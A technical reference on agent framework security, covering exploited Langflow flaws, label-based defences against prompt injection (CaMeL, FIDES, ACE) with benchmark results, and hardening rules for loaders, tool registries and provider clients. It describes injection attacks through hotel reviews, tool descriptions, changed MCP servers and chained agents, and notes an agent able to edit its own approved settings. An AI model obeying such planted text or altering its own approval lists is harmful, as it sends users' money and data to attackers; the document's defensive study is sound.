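Langflow lets users write workflow components in Python, so running user-supplied code is one of its normal functions. In most of these cases, unauthorized people could use that function or something close to it. These cases are failures of authentication more than of the trust boundaries studied here, because the attacker didn't need a model, a saved object or a tool definition to carry the input. The two file-path flaws fit this report's subject better, because outside input determined where Langflow would write or read a file.

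CVE-2026-33017 most resembles the manifest flaws. Langflow lets users publish a workflow, called a flow, that anyone can run without an account. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), the endpoint for public flows accepted flow definitions from visitors. If a visitor sent one, Langflow used it instead of the stored definition and ran any Python code it contained. Aviral Srivastava, who reported the flaw, noted that requiring a login would have broken public flows. His fix was to stop accepting definitions from visitors, so that the endpoint runs only those stored on the server.

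Attackers have already used a flow definition, which is a kind of manifest, to run code. They sent it directly to the victim's server, whereas in the LangSmith case someone had to find the manifest on a public hub and load it. Sysdig saw the first attempts within 20 hours of the advisory of 17 March 2026. No exploit code was public then, and the attackers had worked from the advisory's description.

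CVE-2026-55255 was a missing ownership check that let anyone with an account run another user's flow by supplying its ID. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that Sysdig saw an attacker use it on 25 June, with the prompt "leak api keys". The attacker called the flow and entered the prompt directly, so this wasn't an indirect prompt injection. The same attacker put much more effort into CVE-2026-33017 and made only two requests with the newer flaw. The newer flaw added nothing on a server with a single owner, but it could matter more on a hosted service, because the platform itself would run another customer's flow with that customer's credentials, even if each customer had a separate sandbox.

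### What the decoys recorded

Two of VulnCheck's decoys show what attackers did after getting in. Reiter and colleagues set up the first on 12 May 2026 with automatic login turned on. By 20 May, an attacker had used the file-upload flaw CVE-2026-5027 to get a command shell on it, and later ran a program that collected credentials. VulnCheck investigated on 8 June, 19 days after the break-in, and added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same day. By the dates on that list, it was the fifth Langflow flaw attacked in 2026, although The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* called it the third.

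An attacker entered the second decoy on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, then installed a cryptocurrency miner. On 10 June the attacker turned off the system's audit log, so part of the evidence is missing. Two weeks later someone exploited a second Langflow flaw on the same machine and began looking for other targets. VulnCheck attributes the whole sequence to one attacker, apparently a criminal looking for money.

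VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful exploits of three Langflow flaws across its decoys. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports this as 15,000 attacks on vulnerable Langflow instances, which could be misread as 15,000 victims. The decoys serve no customers, and an automated program can attack the same one many times.

Attacks on CVE-2026-0768 began much later than those on CVE-2026-33017. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* dates the public advisory to 9 January 2026 and the first recorded attempts to 30 August. By 1 September, VulnCheck had logged over 360 attempts from roughly 20 addresses, so there may have been few attackers. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that the attackers hit only decoys in the United Kingdom and looked for Langflow, OpenAI and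 Amazon keys.

The flaw is in a feature that checks the code of custom components. OpenCVE's *Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) places it in the "code" parameter of the validate endpoint and says an attacker can exploit it without logging in. CVE-2025-3248 apparently involves the same endpoint, so it may be hard to tell from an ordinary web log which flaw an attacker was trying to use.

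CISA's catalogue can lag well behind other lists, so it doesn't settle which flaws are under attack. CISA's entry for CVE-2026-0770 came 157 days after VulnCheck's. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports the addition of CVE-2026-9198, which appeared in both lists on 4 August. The page *Langflow <=1.2.x* on the scanning service Pentest-Tools.com lists CVE-2026-0768 as absent from CISA's catalogue despite the recorded attempts.

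Attackers have also compromised real systems, not only decoys. The Stack reports that attackers have breached Langflow instances through CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that criminals have used CVE-2025-3248 in ransomware campaigns. Nobody seems to have published a count of the organizations affected.

### The October reports and IBM's bulletins

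On 18 October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported "active exploitation attempts" against a critical code-execution flaw. Attempts are weaker evidence than a breach, and the article's summary doesn't identify the flaw. It may be CVE-2026-93674, which was published eleven days earlier and which Pentest-Tools.com describes in *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2* as code execution without a login, but the timing is the only link.

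IBM owns Langflow, and its security bulletin *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* covers flaws in tool server settings, including weak checks on commands and configuration. According to AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory*, one of these flaws, CVE-2026-9077, let an attacker bypass the rule that only the local machine could create MCP server settings. Version 1.11.0 fixes it. A related flaw, CVE-2026-105740, lets a logged-in user run commands through STDIO settings, as in OX's case. Pentest-Tools.com's *Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0* lists it as absent from CISA's catalogue, and none of these flaws is on VulnCheck's list of twelve.

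Two other bulletins concern Langflow's code-running features. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* covers custom components and code that Langflow's built-in assistant generates, and describes attackers who already have an account. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports on the bulletin of 24 August, which covers three flaws. An attacker can exploit one without a login, but only if the operator has turned on communication between agents and published a flow that needs no authentication.

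The bulletin of 28 October, which Trent describes, combines missing authentication with a code-running feature:

1. The attacker sends a request to Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default, and receives an administrator's session (CVE-2026-93680). Earlier fixes had shortened how long the session lasted but still gave one to anybody who asked.
2. With that session, the attacker connects to Langflow's own MCP endpoint and lists its tools, some of which create and run flows.
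3. The attacker creates a flow that contains Python code and has Langflow run it (CVE-2026-110186).

MCP was a convenient entry point for the attacker, but the tools and their descriptions were genuine. No outside party had to define a tool or change the command that starts a server. On 22 October, IBM released version 1.13.0, which turns automatic login off by default in official packages. More than nine months earlier, OX had reported an attack that relied on automatic login. In early November, Trent found neither flaw in CISA's catalogue and found no confirmed attacks.

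### Why an attack on the other boundaries might go unseen

No public record seems to confirm a criminal attack through a serialized object, a shared manifest from a hub, or a malicious tool description. CVE-2026-33017 is the closest case. Thenote.app's summary mentions a public demonstration of Porat's LangGraph chain but no exploitation.

One explanation is that such attacks are rare. Attackers who can take over a Langflow server with a single request have little reason to write a travel prompt and wait for a developer to pull it. The attackers on VulnCheck's decoys wanted credentials and computing power, and got both through much simpler flaws.

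But the decoys could hardly have recorded the more indirect attacks. A decoy only records connections made to it. No developer uses it to pull prompts from a hub or install a stranger's tool server, and it has no users with saved conversations, so an attack that begins when the victim loads something would never reach it, however common such attacks were elsewhere.

Web application firewalls, which inspect incoming requests, and endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious programs and files on a machine, often miss attacks deep inside a framework's code, according to thenote.app. In the travel assistant, a request to reopen an old conversation looks like normal traffic. If the loader then builds a harmful object inside the program that is already running, no new program has to start, so endpoint detection software may miss the attack too. In the LangGraph attack, the forged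 checkpoint existed only in the results of a query, so an investigator who searched the table afterwards would not find it.

A shared prompt that redirects model calls may leave even less evidence. The assistant's log would show a successful call to the expected model, and nothing would look wrong unless the log also recorded the address the call went to. The stolen API key might lead to an unexpected bill months later, with no clue to how the key was taken.

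When a malicious tool description causes a harmful action, the log may contain a valid call to a registered tool. The log won't show why the model made that call unless the application saved the description the model received, and the server may since have restored the original description. Trent advises operators to log tool calls and their results, which would record the harmful action but not the description that caused it.

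## Theory and tests of tracking where data came from

Logs often don't show whose text led to a tool call, so several research groups track this while the agent runs. They use information-flow control, which security researchers developed for ordinary programs in the 1970s. Every value carries a label that records its origin or secrecy, and code outside the model checks the labels before a tool runs.

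### Why a prompt can't work like a database query

In a parameterized query, the application sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as "find hotels where the city is ?", and sends the city separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so the city can't become part of the command, whatever characters it contains. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer parameterized filter values but not filter keys.

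A prompt has no placeholder that keeps data separate from the command. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent turns the whole conversation into a single string before each call to the model. Even with role markers, the remaining text in that string can still change the command. Training can only make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text.

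### Labels and the rule for combining them

The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. The user's request and the developer's instructions start as trusted, and a hotel review starts as untrusted. If the program computes a value *y* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

label(*y*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ label(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ).

The join, written ⊔, returns the least trusted of the input labels, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Static taint analysis applies the same rule to code, but here it applies to actual values in a running agent. A model's reply also counts as a computed value, and its input is the entire conversation, even if the model ignored the review.

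A more detailed integrity label can list everyone who might have written a value, and the join combines the lists. A secrecy label can list everyone allowed to read the value, and the join keeps only the names on every list. If the traveller and the hotel may read a passport scan, and the traveller and her employer may read an itinerary, only the traveller may read a document made from both.

Costa and colleagues allow a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if

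label(*f*) ⊔ label(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*a*ₙ) = trusted,

where label(*f*) is the label of the decision to call the tool *f*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are its arguments. A separate rule covers secrets. A tool may send a value over a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the value. The secrecy rule alone wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account, because such a payment need not reveal anything secret.

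### A review that tries to redirect a payment

Suppose a user asks the travel assistant to use reviews to pick the quietest of three Lisbon hotels and then pay its deposit. The hotels' account numbers are in the operator's database. One reviewer claims that the hotel has changed banks and tells the assistant to pay into a different account. Under the basic rule, the labels change as follows.

| Step | Label of the conversation afterwards |
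|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted |
| The assistant reads the account numbers from the operator's database | Trusted |
| The assistant reads the reviews | Untrusted |
| The model asks for a payment | Untrusted, so the check refuses the payment |

The check doesn't need to recognize the attack, but it would also block a payment to the hotel's real account, because the model chose that account after reading the reviews.

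The assistant can do better by storing the reviews in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and may answer only "hotel 1", "hotel 2" or "hotel 3". The planning model reads this answer and copies the matching account number from the operator's database record.

The payment still depends on an untrusted value, so the operator's policy has to make an exception for answers from a short fixed list. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is far too little to encode an account number. A dishonest reviewer can still influence which of the three hotels gets the booking.

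### CaMeL writes the program first

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads outside content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its operation:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program in restricted Python that contains all the tool calls the task might need.
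2. An interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns hotel reviews, the interpreter stores them in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. If the program needs a fact from the reviews, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything the program computes from it.
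5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tags of the arguments.

The first three steps provide control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data can select among branches already in the program but can't add a tool call. The data can still influence the arguments, and the policies are meant to prevent that. Both protections assume that the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter tracks every value correctly.

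### FIDES hides only what it has to

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time:

1. The framework labels every message and every field of a tool's result.
2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation, the framework puts it in a variable. An email's date may stay visible while its body is hidden.
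3. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool unread, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it adds the content to the conversation, which then takes the less trusted label.
4. Before each tool call, the framework checks the labels against the policy.

FIDES can therefore adapt its plan to trusted results, which CaMeL's privileged model never sees. It can also record an answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy could accept an answer limited to a choice among three hotels. The researchers left this restriction out of their main tests because few tasks needed it.

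They prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out copying a secret directly to a place where an attacker can read it. An attacker who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret. Preventing that would block almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, so they accept the weaker property. For the proof, they also assume the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

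### ACE plans without knowing the tools

CaMeL and FIDES both give the planning model tool descriptions, which come from the server's operator when a tool is remote. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, show the risk with an attack on an earlier system, IsolateGPT. A taxi app's description told the planner to leave out a competing app, and the user received only one fare. In ACE, which treats an app's description, parameter schema and output as potentially malicious, a request goes through four stages:

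1. A planning model reads only the user's request and, optionally, a trusted summary of the environment. It invents the tools it would like to have, such as "document loader", and writes a program that uses them.
2. For each invented tool, ACE looks for installed tools with similar descriptions. A model then judges each pair separately, so one tool's description can't influence the decision about another.
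3. A static analysis checks the completed program for forbidden flows, such as financial data going to a tool cleared only for personal data.
4. An orchestrator runs the program, with each tool in its own container and with only the permissions it needs.

An installed tool can't change the order of steps or remove a competitor, but it can still be chosen for its description. In 2,000 runs on the ASB benchmark, ACE picked the attacker's tool three times because its description suited the task. Li and colleagues don't count these as violations, since the hidden instructions played no part. But an attacker can deliberately write a suitable description, and the tool would then receive whatever data the plan sends it.

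| | CaMeL | FIDES | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planning model reads | The request and tool descriptions | The request, tool descriptions, trusted results and anything it opens | The request and an optional trusted summary |
| When the plan is fixed | Before any tool runs | Never, because the model plans step by step | Before any tool runs |
| When the labels are checked | Before each tool call | Before each tool call | Before the program starts |
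| Main assumptions | Honest tool descriptions and a correct interpreter | Honest tool descriptions and private, unaltered model calls | A correct orchestrator and static analysis |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their analysis is complete, because Python's behaviour is too complex to model fully.

### What the systems achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four task groups. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

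| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off. With checks on, none succeeded against either. However, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore confirms that the checks work when the labels are right, but the test didn't measure how often a developer would label the data correctly without knowing where the attacks were.

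ACE blocked every attack in InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. It used the expected tool in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and in about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. On LangChain's own tool-use tasks, where the answer also had to be right, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A request cost $0.01 to $0.55 and took 11 to 21 seconds with those two models. The cost rises with the number of tools because ACE may need a separate model call to compare each invented tool with each installed one.

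Two groups reran CaMeL in 2026. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands used AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original developers, ran it on newer models without policies. They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and made 949 attack attempts for each model and set-up.

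| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models apparently cope better with having to plan in advance. But CaMeL could not improve GPT-5.5's security against this set of attacks, so an operator who looked only at these numbers would conclude that it just made the model complete fewer tasks. The researchers warn against that conclusion because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and a real attacker would adapt.

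Many benchmark attacks are also easy for these designs to stop. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking set need a tool or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. Fixing the plan in advance defeats those attacks without any labels, so only the other 47 test the label checks.

### Safe agents that are unsafe together

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent tests all worked the same way. In one demonstration, a user asked a main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained a planted instruction. The main agent never passed this text to its privileged model, but it included the summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted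 instruction and added an email to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a system has at least two agents that can pass results on and at least one tool with untrusted output, some user request will let untrusted data reach an agent as an instruction.

Their fix splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data must go in the variables, much like the values in a parameterized query. After this change, no attack succeeded in the same tests. Task completion on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

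### Lost usefulness and labels that spread

The ordinary agent with label checks completed only 20% of the Slack tasks because one untrusted message restricts everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES uses variables to reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of channels it didn't need, and the result made the whole conversation untrusted.

Better models make fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues also point to research on identifying which messages influenced a reply and regenerating it from those alone, so that the reply can keep a more trusted label.

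Planning in advance also causes failures unrelated to labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL often failed because a result showed the need for a step that the program didn't contain. In some cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the main program continued without accounting for the change. The travel assistant could book a room for the wrong weekend this way, even without an attack.

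Strict rules against using untrusted data make some tasks impossible. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. Garby and colleagues allow this through endorsement, an explicit step in the program that marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. Their agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks were on this kind of task and replaced the real file with a malicious payment request. The agent's program chooses what to endorse before it reads any outside data, so the file's contents can't influence that choice, but a carelessly written program can still endorse too much.

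The developers of TypeGuard, a similar system, suggest instead asking the user to confirm flows that no secure policy would allow. This works for a rare payment, but if the assistant asks about every step, users will probably start approving without reading.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted and which tools are consequential. Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies out of their tests partly because any set they chose would have been arbitrary. ACE requires a clearance for every tool and a sensitivity level for every request, and few ordinary users would know how to set these.

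Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo, which suggests that the rules can be short. Labelling the data takes more work because it depends on what each field of each tool's result contains, and mistakes may go unnoticed. In Garby and colleagues' system, an unlabelled value counts as trusted and public, so if a developer adds a review source and forgets to label it, every review from it passes the integrity check. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, and the developer would notice the omission when legitimate calls failed.

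### Harm inside a permitted action

Labels don't show whether a statement is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, as its plan requires. In the travel assistant, fake praise could likewise steer the booking to a noisy hotel. An operator could ban untrusted text from messages, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of reviews.

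Garby and colleagues compared the attacks that still succeeded against several such systems. In most of them, the agent either made a payment because a file instructed it to, or repeated text from hotel reviews, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. The researchers conclude that these cases mark the limit of the method, since independently designed systems failed to stop the same ones.

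A plan can also permit too much. In two runs with policies off, the user told CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's author could then choose which tools to call. Control-flow integrity held, because the attack only selected branches already in the program, but it no longer protected the user.

### Gaps in the tracking

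A label check is only as reliable as the code that updates the labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "book" and changes it to "wait" if a review mentions building work. If no review mentions it, the second assignment never runs. CaMeL's interpreter updates a label only when it runs an assignment, so the variable stays trusted even though its value depended on the reviews. Garby and colleagues point out that researchers described this kind of gap in the 1970s. The multi-agent version of CaMeL has the same gap.

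CaMeL has another gap outside its interpreter. It retries failed runs, and whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a property called noninterference. This roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proofs were checked by the program Lean and cover the same interpreter that calls the model. An endorsement deliberately weakens the integrity guarantee but leaves the guarantee for secrets intact.

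### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

The alternative is to make the model itself resist injected instructions, or to filter its inputs and outputs. These defences reduce usefulness less, and many perform well against a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates as low as 1% against two prompting defences, one that marks the source of text and one that repeats the user's request after that text. When the attacks could adapt to the defence, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

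Recent models do better but are still vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could read the full conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, but even a 0.5% rate is a risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. The researchers found that a model's family and training method affected its resistance more than its general ability did.

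Fine-tuning a model to separate instructions from data also helps only partly. Li and colleagues tested a small model fine-tuned with one such method, StruQ, and 7% of the InjecAgent attacks still succeeded.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test of nine set-ups in which a model had to protect secrets in its prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a check of the replies in application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking replies for secrets is easier than filtering tool calls, because a call that pays a stranger may look exactly like one that pays a hotel.

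### The framework code that every guarantee relies on

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its protections to hold. Dehghantanha includes in this base the schema validators, the storage for secrets and the layer that runs tools. Dehghantanha doesn't list the loader for saved state or the client that calls the model, but the label checks depend on both.

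None of the three papers tests its design against the flaws in the earlier case reports. The table gives this reference's own assessment of how four known kinds of flaw would affect an agent with label checks, using FIDES as the example.

| Component | What the check assumes | How a known flaw would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool registry | A tool's name leads to the function that the developer approved | A remote tool takes over the name of the payment tool, and the check approves the call because its labels are fine |
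| Tool code | The framework knows what data each tool reads and writes | An update adds a hidden action inside the tool, where no label check takes place |
| Deserializer | Saved data comes back with its original labels | A forged checkpoint marks a review as trusted, or runs a command while the framework is still loading it |
| Provider client | Nobody outside can read or alter the model's messages | A shared prompt sends the calls to a stranger's server, which returns a payment request with the stranger's account number |

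In the provider client case, FIDES gives the model's reply the combined label of everything the framework sent to the model. If the conversation contained only trusted messages, the stranger's reply would also be labeled trusted, and the payment would pass the check. Costa and colleagues' theorem would still be correct, because it assumes that model calls are private and that the agent's configuration is trustworthy, and a manifest that changes the endpoint breaks those assumptions.

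Garby and colleagues' verified interpreter relies on outside code too. Their proof assumes the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks in the sensitive tools. It doesn't cover the libraries those tools use, so a tool that passes a city name to eval() would remain vulnerable if its label check allowed untrusted city names.

ACE would contain some of these failures better, because a tool with malicious code runs in a container with limited permissions and receives only the data its step requires. The orchestrator and the planning model's client are outside that container. ACE also handles only one request at a time, so a product that let travellers resume old conversations would have to add a loader for saved state to the trusted part of the system.

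## Specifications and patches that enforce the boundary in framework code

Label checks work only if the loader, the tool registry and the provider client are sound. Seven rules for that code would have stopped most of the attacks in the case reports. The list is this reference's own and draws on the frameworks' patches and on official guidance:

1. Parse outside data into plain values, such as strings, numbers and lists, before building any objects.
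2. Build only classes that the developer has named.
3. Register a tool only when the developer explicitly asks for it.
4. Tie each approval to a hash of the tool's code, description and schema.
5. Send each credential only to the hosts it belongs to.
6. Send every other outgoing request through one function that checks the address.
7. Run tool processes with as few privileges as possible.

### From outside data to objects

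Under the first rule, the travel assistant reads a saved conversation as ordinary dictionaries. The developer's function takes the text from each one, checks that it is a string and creates a message. It ignores any "lc" key in the saved data, so an attacker can change the text but can't choose a class.

A framework with hundreds of classes can't easily have a separate function for each, so it also needs the second rule. In the advisory that OSV reproduces, LangChain's maintainers advise developers to use load() only on trusted manifests or objects from trusted storage, with a narrow list of permitted classes. They warn against using it as a general parser for request bodies, tool inputs or chat messages. Future versions will require callers to list the objects the loader may build. This is safer than a default because developers will have to think about the list.

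These changes break compatibility. According to Fluid Attacks' *FLAT-0PAIL*, an entry in the security company's database, LangChain is deprecating the older features that relied on broad loading, and applications should move to newer ones. An operator with years of saved conversations may also have to convert them. The safest way is to run the old loader once, in an isolated process without secrets or network access, and save the results in a plain format.

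The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) raises a similar concern about MCP, which leaves each implementer to validate serialized data. The agency compares the problem to insecure deserialization, which the web security non-profit OWASP put on its list of major web risks in 2017.

### A registry that remembers what someone approved

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash, so a framework can store the hash of a tool that somebody has reviewed and compare it with the tool it is about to use. A registry that follows the third and fourth rules could work like this:

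```
connect(label):
    server = operator_settings[label]
    if server is local:
        program = hash(server.command, server.arguments, server.files)
        if program != approved[label]:
            stop("new or changed program")
        start the server in a sandbox
    for tool in server.list_tools():
        register(label, tool)

register(label, tool):
    key = (label, tool.name)
    if key in registry:
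        stop("duplicate name")
    if hash(tool.definition) != approved[key]:
        stop("new or changed definition")
    registry[key] = tool
```

A missing approval counts as a mismatch. The registry needs two checks because the client has to start a local server before it can read the server's tool list.

Suppose the travel assistant's developer has approved a remote server under the label "hotels", with one tool called *search_hotels*. If the server's operator then makes the traveller's passport number a required parameter, the definition's hash changes, and the registry refuses the tool until the developer has looked at the new schema. If the server also starts to offer a tool called *book_room*, the registry refuses that too, because nobody approved it. Even if the developer approved it, it couldn't replace the developer's own *book_room*, because the two tools' keys have different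 labels.

The key is a pair because MCP allows dots in tool names. If the framework joined the two parts with a dot, the label "hotels" with the tool "lisbon.search" and the label "hotels.lisbon" with the tool "search" would both become "hotels.lisbon.search". When the framework has to give the model a single name for each tool, it can avoid this collision by banning dots in labels.

The hash of a local server has to cover the files that will run, including the libraries they use. A settings entry may name a server for a package runner to fetch, and the entry stays the same when the publisher releases new code. The operator therefore needs to install an exact version, hash the installed copy and run only that copy.

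For a remote server, the framework can hash the definition but not the code. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that a remote operator can change descriptions at any time without the user doing anything, while a local package changes only when the user installs an update. The registry detects a changed description in both cases, but it can't detect when a remote operator changes what the tool does and leaves the description the same.

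The NSA reports a case where checking definitions would have helped. Researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's messages. The agency warns that a trusted server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval.

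### How other developer tools ask for approval

Hirschberg compares the ways in which common developer tools ask before they run commands from a file. The strength ratings are his own.

| What can run a command | When the user has to approve | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv's settings file | The first time and after every edit | Strong |
| VS Code's task file | Once for each folder | Medium |
| An MCP server in Claude Desktop or Cursor | Once for each server, with a restart of the client | Medium |
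| Installation scripts in npm packages | Not by default, although users can turn the scripts off | Weak |
| The start-up command of a Dev Container | Never | None |
| Plugins for Docker's command line | Never | None |

direnv loads a project's settings when a developer opens its folder in a terminal. The settings file is a shell script and can therefore run any command. direnv won't run it until the developer approves it, and it ties that approval to a hash of the file's contents. After any edit, the hash no longer matches and direnv asks again. Hirschberg suggests that MCP adopt something similar.

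VS Code's approval is weaker because it covers a folder and anything anyone adds to it later. Hirschberg reports that North Korean hackers have used VS Code task files to attack developers during fake job interviews. Once the developer has marked the folder as trusted, a malicious task in a later update runs without further approval.

Copying direnv's approach is not enough for an agent. The file that direnv hashes contains the commands themselves, but a tool server's settings usually just name a program stored elsewhere, so a hash of the settings would not detect changes to that program. The approvals also have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. Windsurf's agent could edit the editor's MCP settings, and an agent that can edit the list of approved hashes can approve its own changes.

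### What renewed approval costs

Tools change often, and most changes are harmless. If the hotel server's developers release a new version every week, somebody has to approve it every week or the assistant loses its hotel search. Postponing the update may be worse, because it could contain a security fix.

A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change is malicious. Kan and colleagues make the same point about integrity checks. They add that these checks can disrupt legitimate maintenance and that reviewers may miss obfuscated malicious code. They cite ETDI, a proposal to add digital signatures and version records to tool definitions. A signature could let routine updates through with fewer questions, but it only shows who published them. In the XZ Utils case, which they also cite, a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor to a widely used compression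 library.

Approval fatigue is worse when the agent asks before every call. Developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, according to a post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers. The registry requests approval once per release instead of once per call. In a hosted product, the request goes to the developer, so travellers never see it. The framework can make the review easier by showing only what changed, such as one added parameter.

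### A provider client that chooses its own address

The fifth rule applies to the API key that goes with every model call. In this sketch, the address comes from the operator's settings, and the function that attaches the key checks the address again:

```
call_model(provider, manifest, conversation):
    settings = operator_settings[provider]
    model = manifest.model
    if model not in settings.models:
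        stop("model not approved")
    request = {
        model: model,
        messages: label_by_origin(manifest.text, conversation),
        tools: approved tools from the registry
    }
    reply = send(settings.url, settings.key_name, request)
    return parse_as_plain_data(reply)

send(url, key_name, request):
    key = secrets[key_name]
    if url.scheme != "https" or url.host not in key.hosts:
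        stop("this key may not go to this host")
    return post(url, key.value, request, follow_redirects=False)
```

When the travel assistant loads a shared prompt whose base URL points to the publisher's server, call_model() reads only the prompt's text and the model name, so the traveller's question goes to the usual provider. If another part of the framework passes in the wrong address, the check in send() stops the request before anything is sent, so the stranger's server doesn't receive the key, the question or the retrieved reviews. The check has to match the whole host name, because a stranger can register an address that contains the provider's name.

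The client also ignores the manifest's headers, because a header could contain the publisher's own API key for the same provider. That key would place the conversation in the publisher's account even though the host is correct.

label_by_origin() decides each message's role from the part of the program that supplied it. If a traveller's browser sends a message history, the client accepts only the traveller's own text from it and takes the assistant's earlier replies from the server's records. Because the developer has reviewed the shared prompt, its text may become a system message. Text from a hotel review may not.

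Companies can still use their own gateways if the operator adds each one to the settings, with a separate key that may go only to that host. A shared prompt that needs an endpoint that isn't in the settings will fail at first, which is less convenient than working immediately. But the framework can report the requested address so that the operator, who owns the key, can decide whether to add it.

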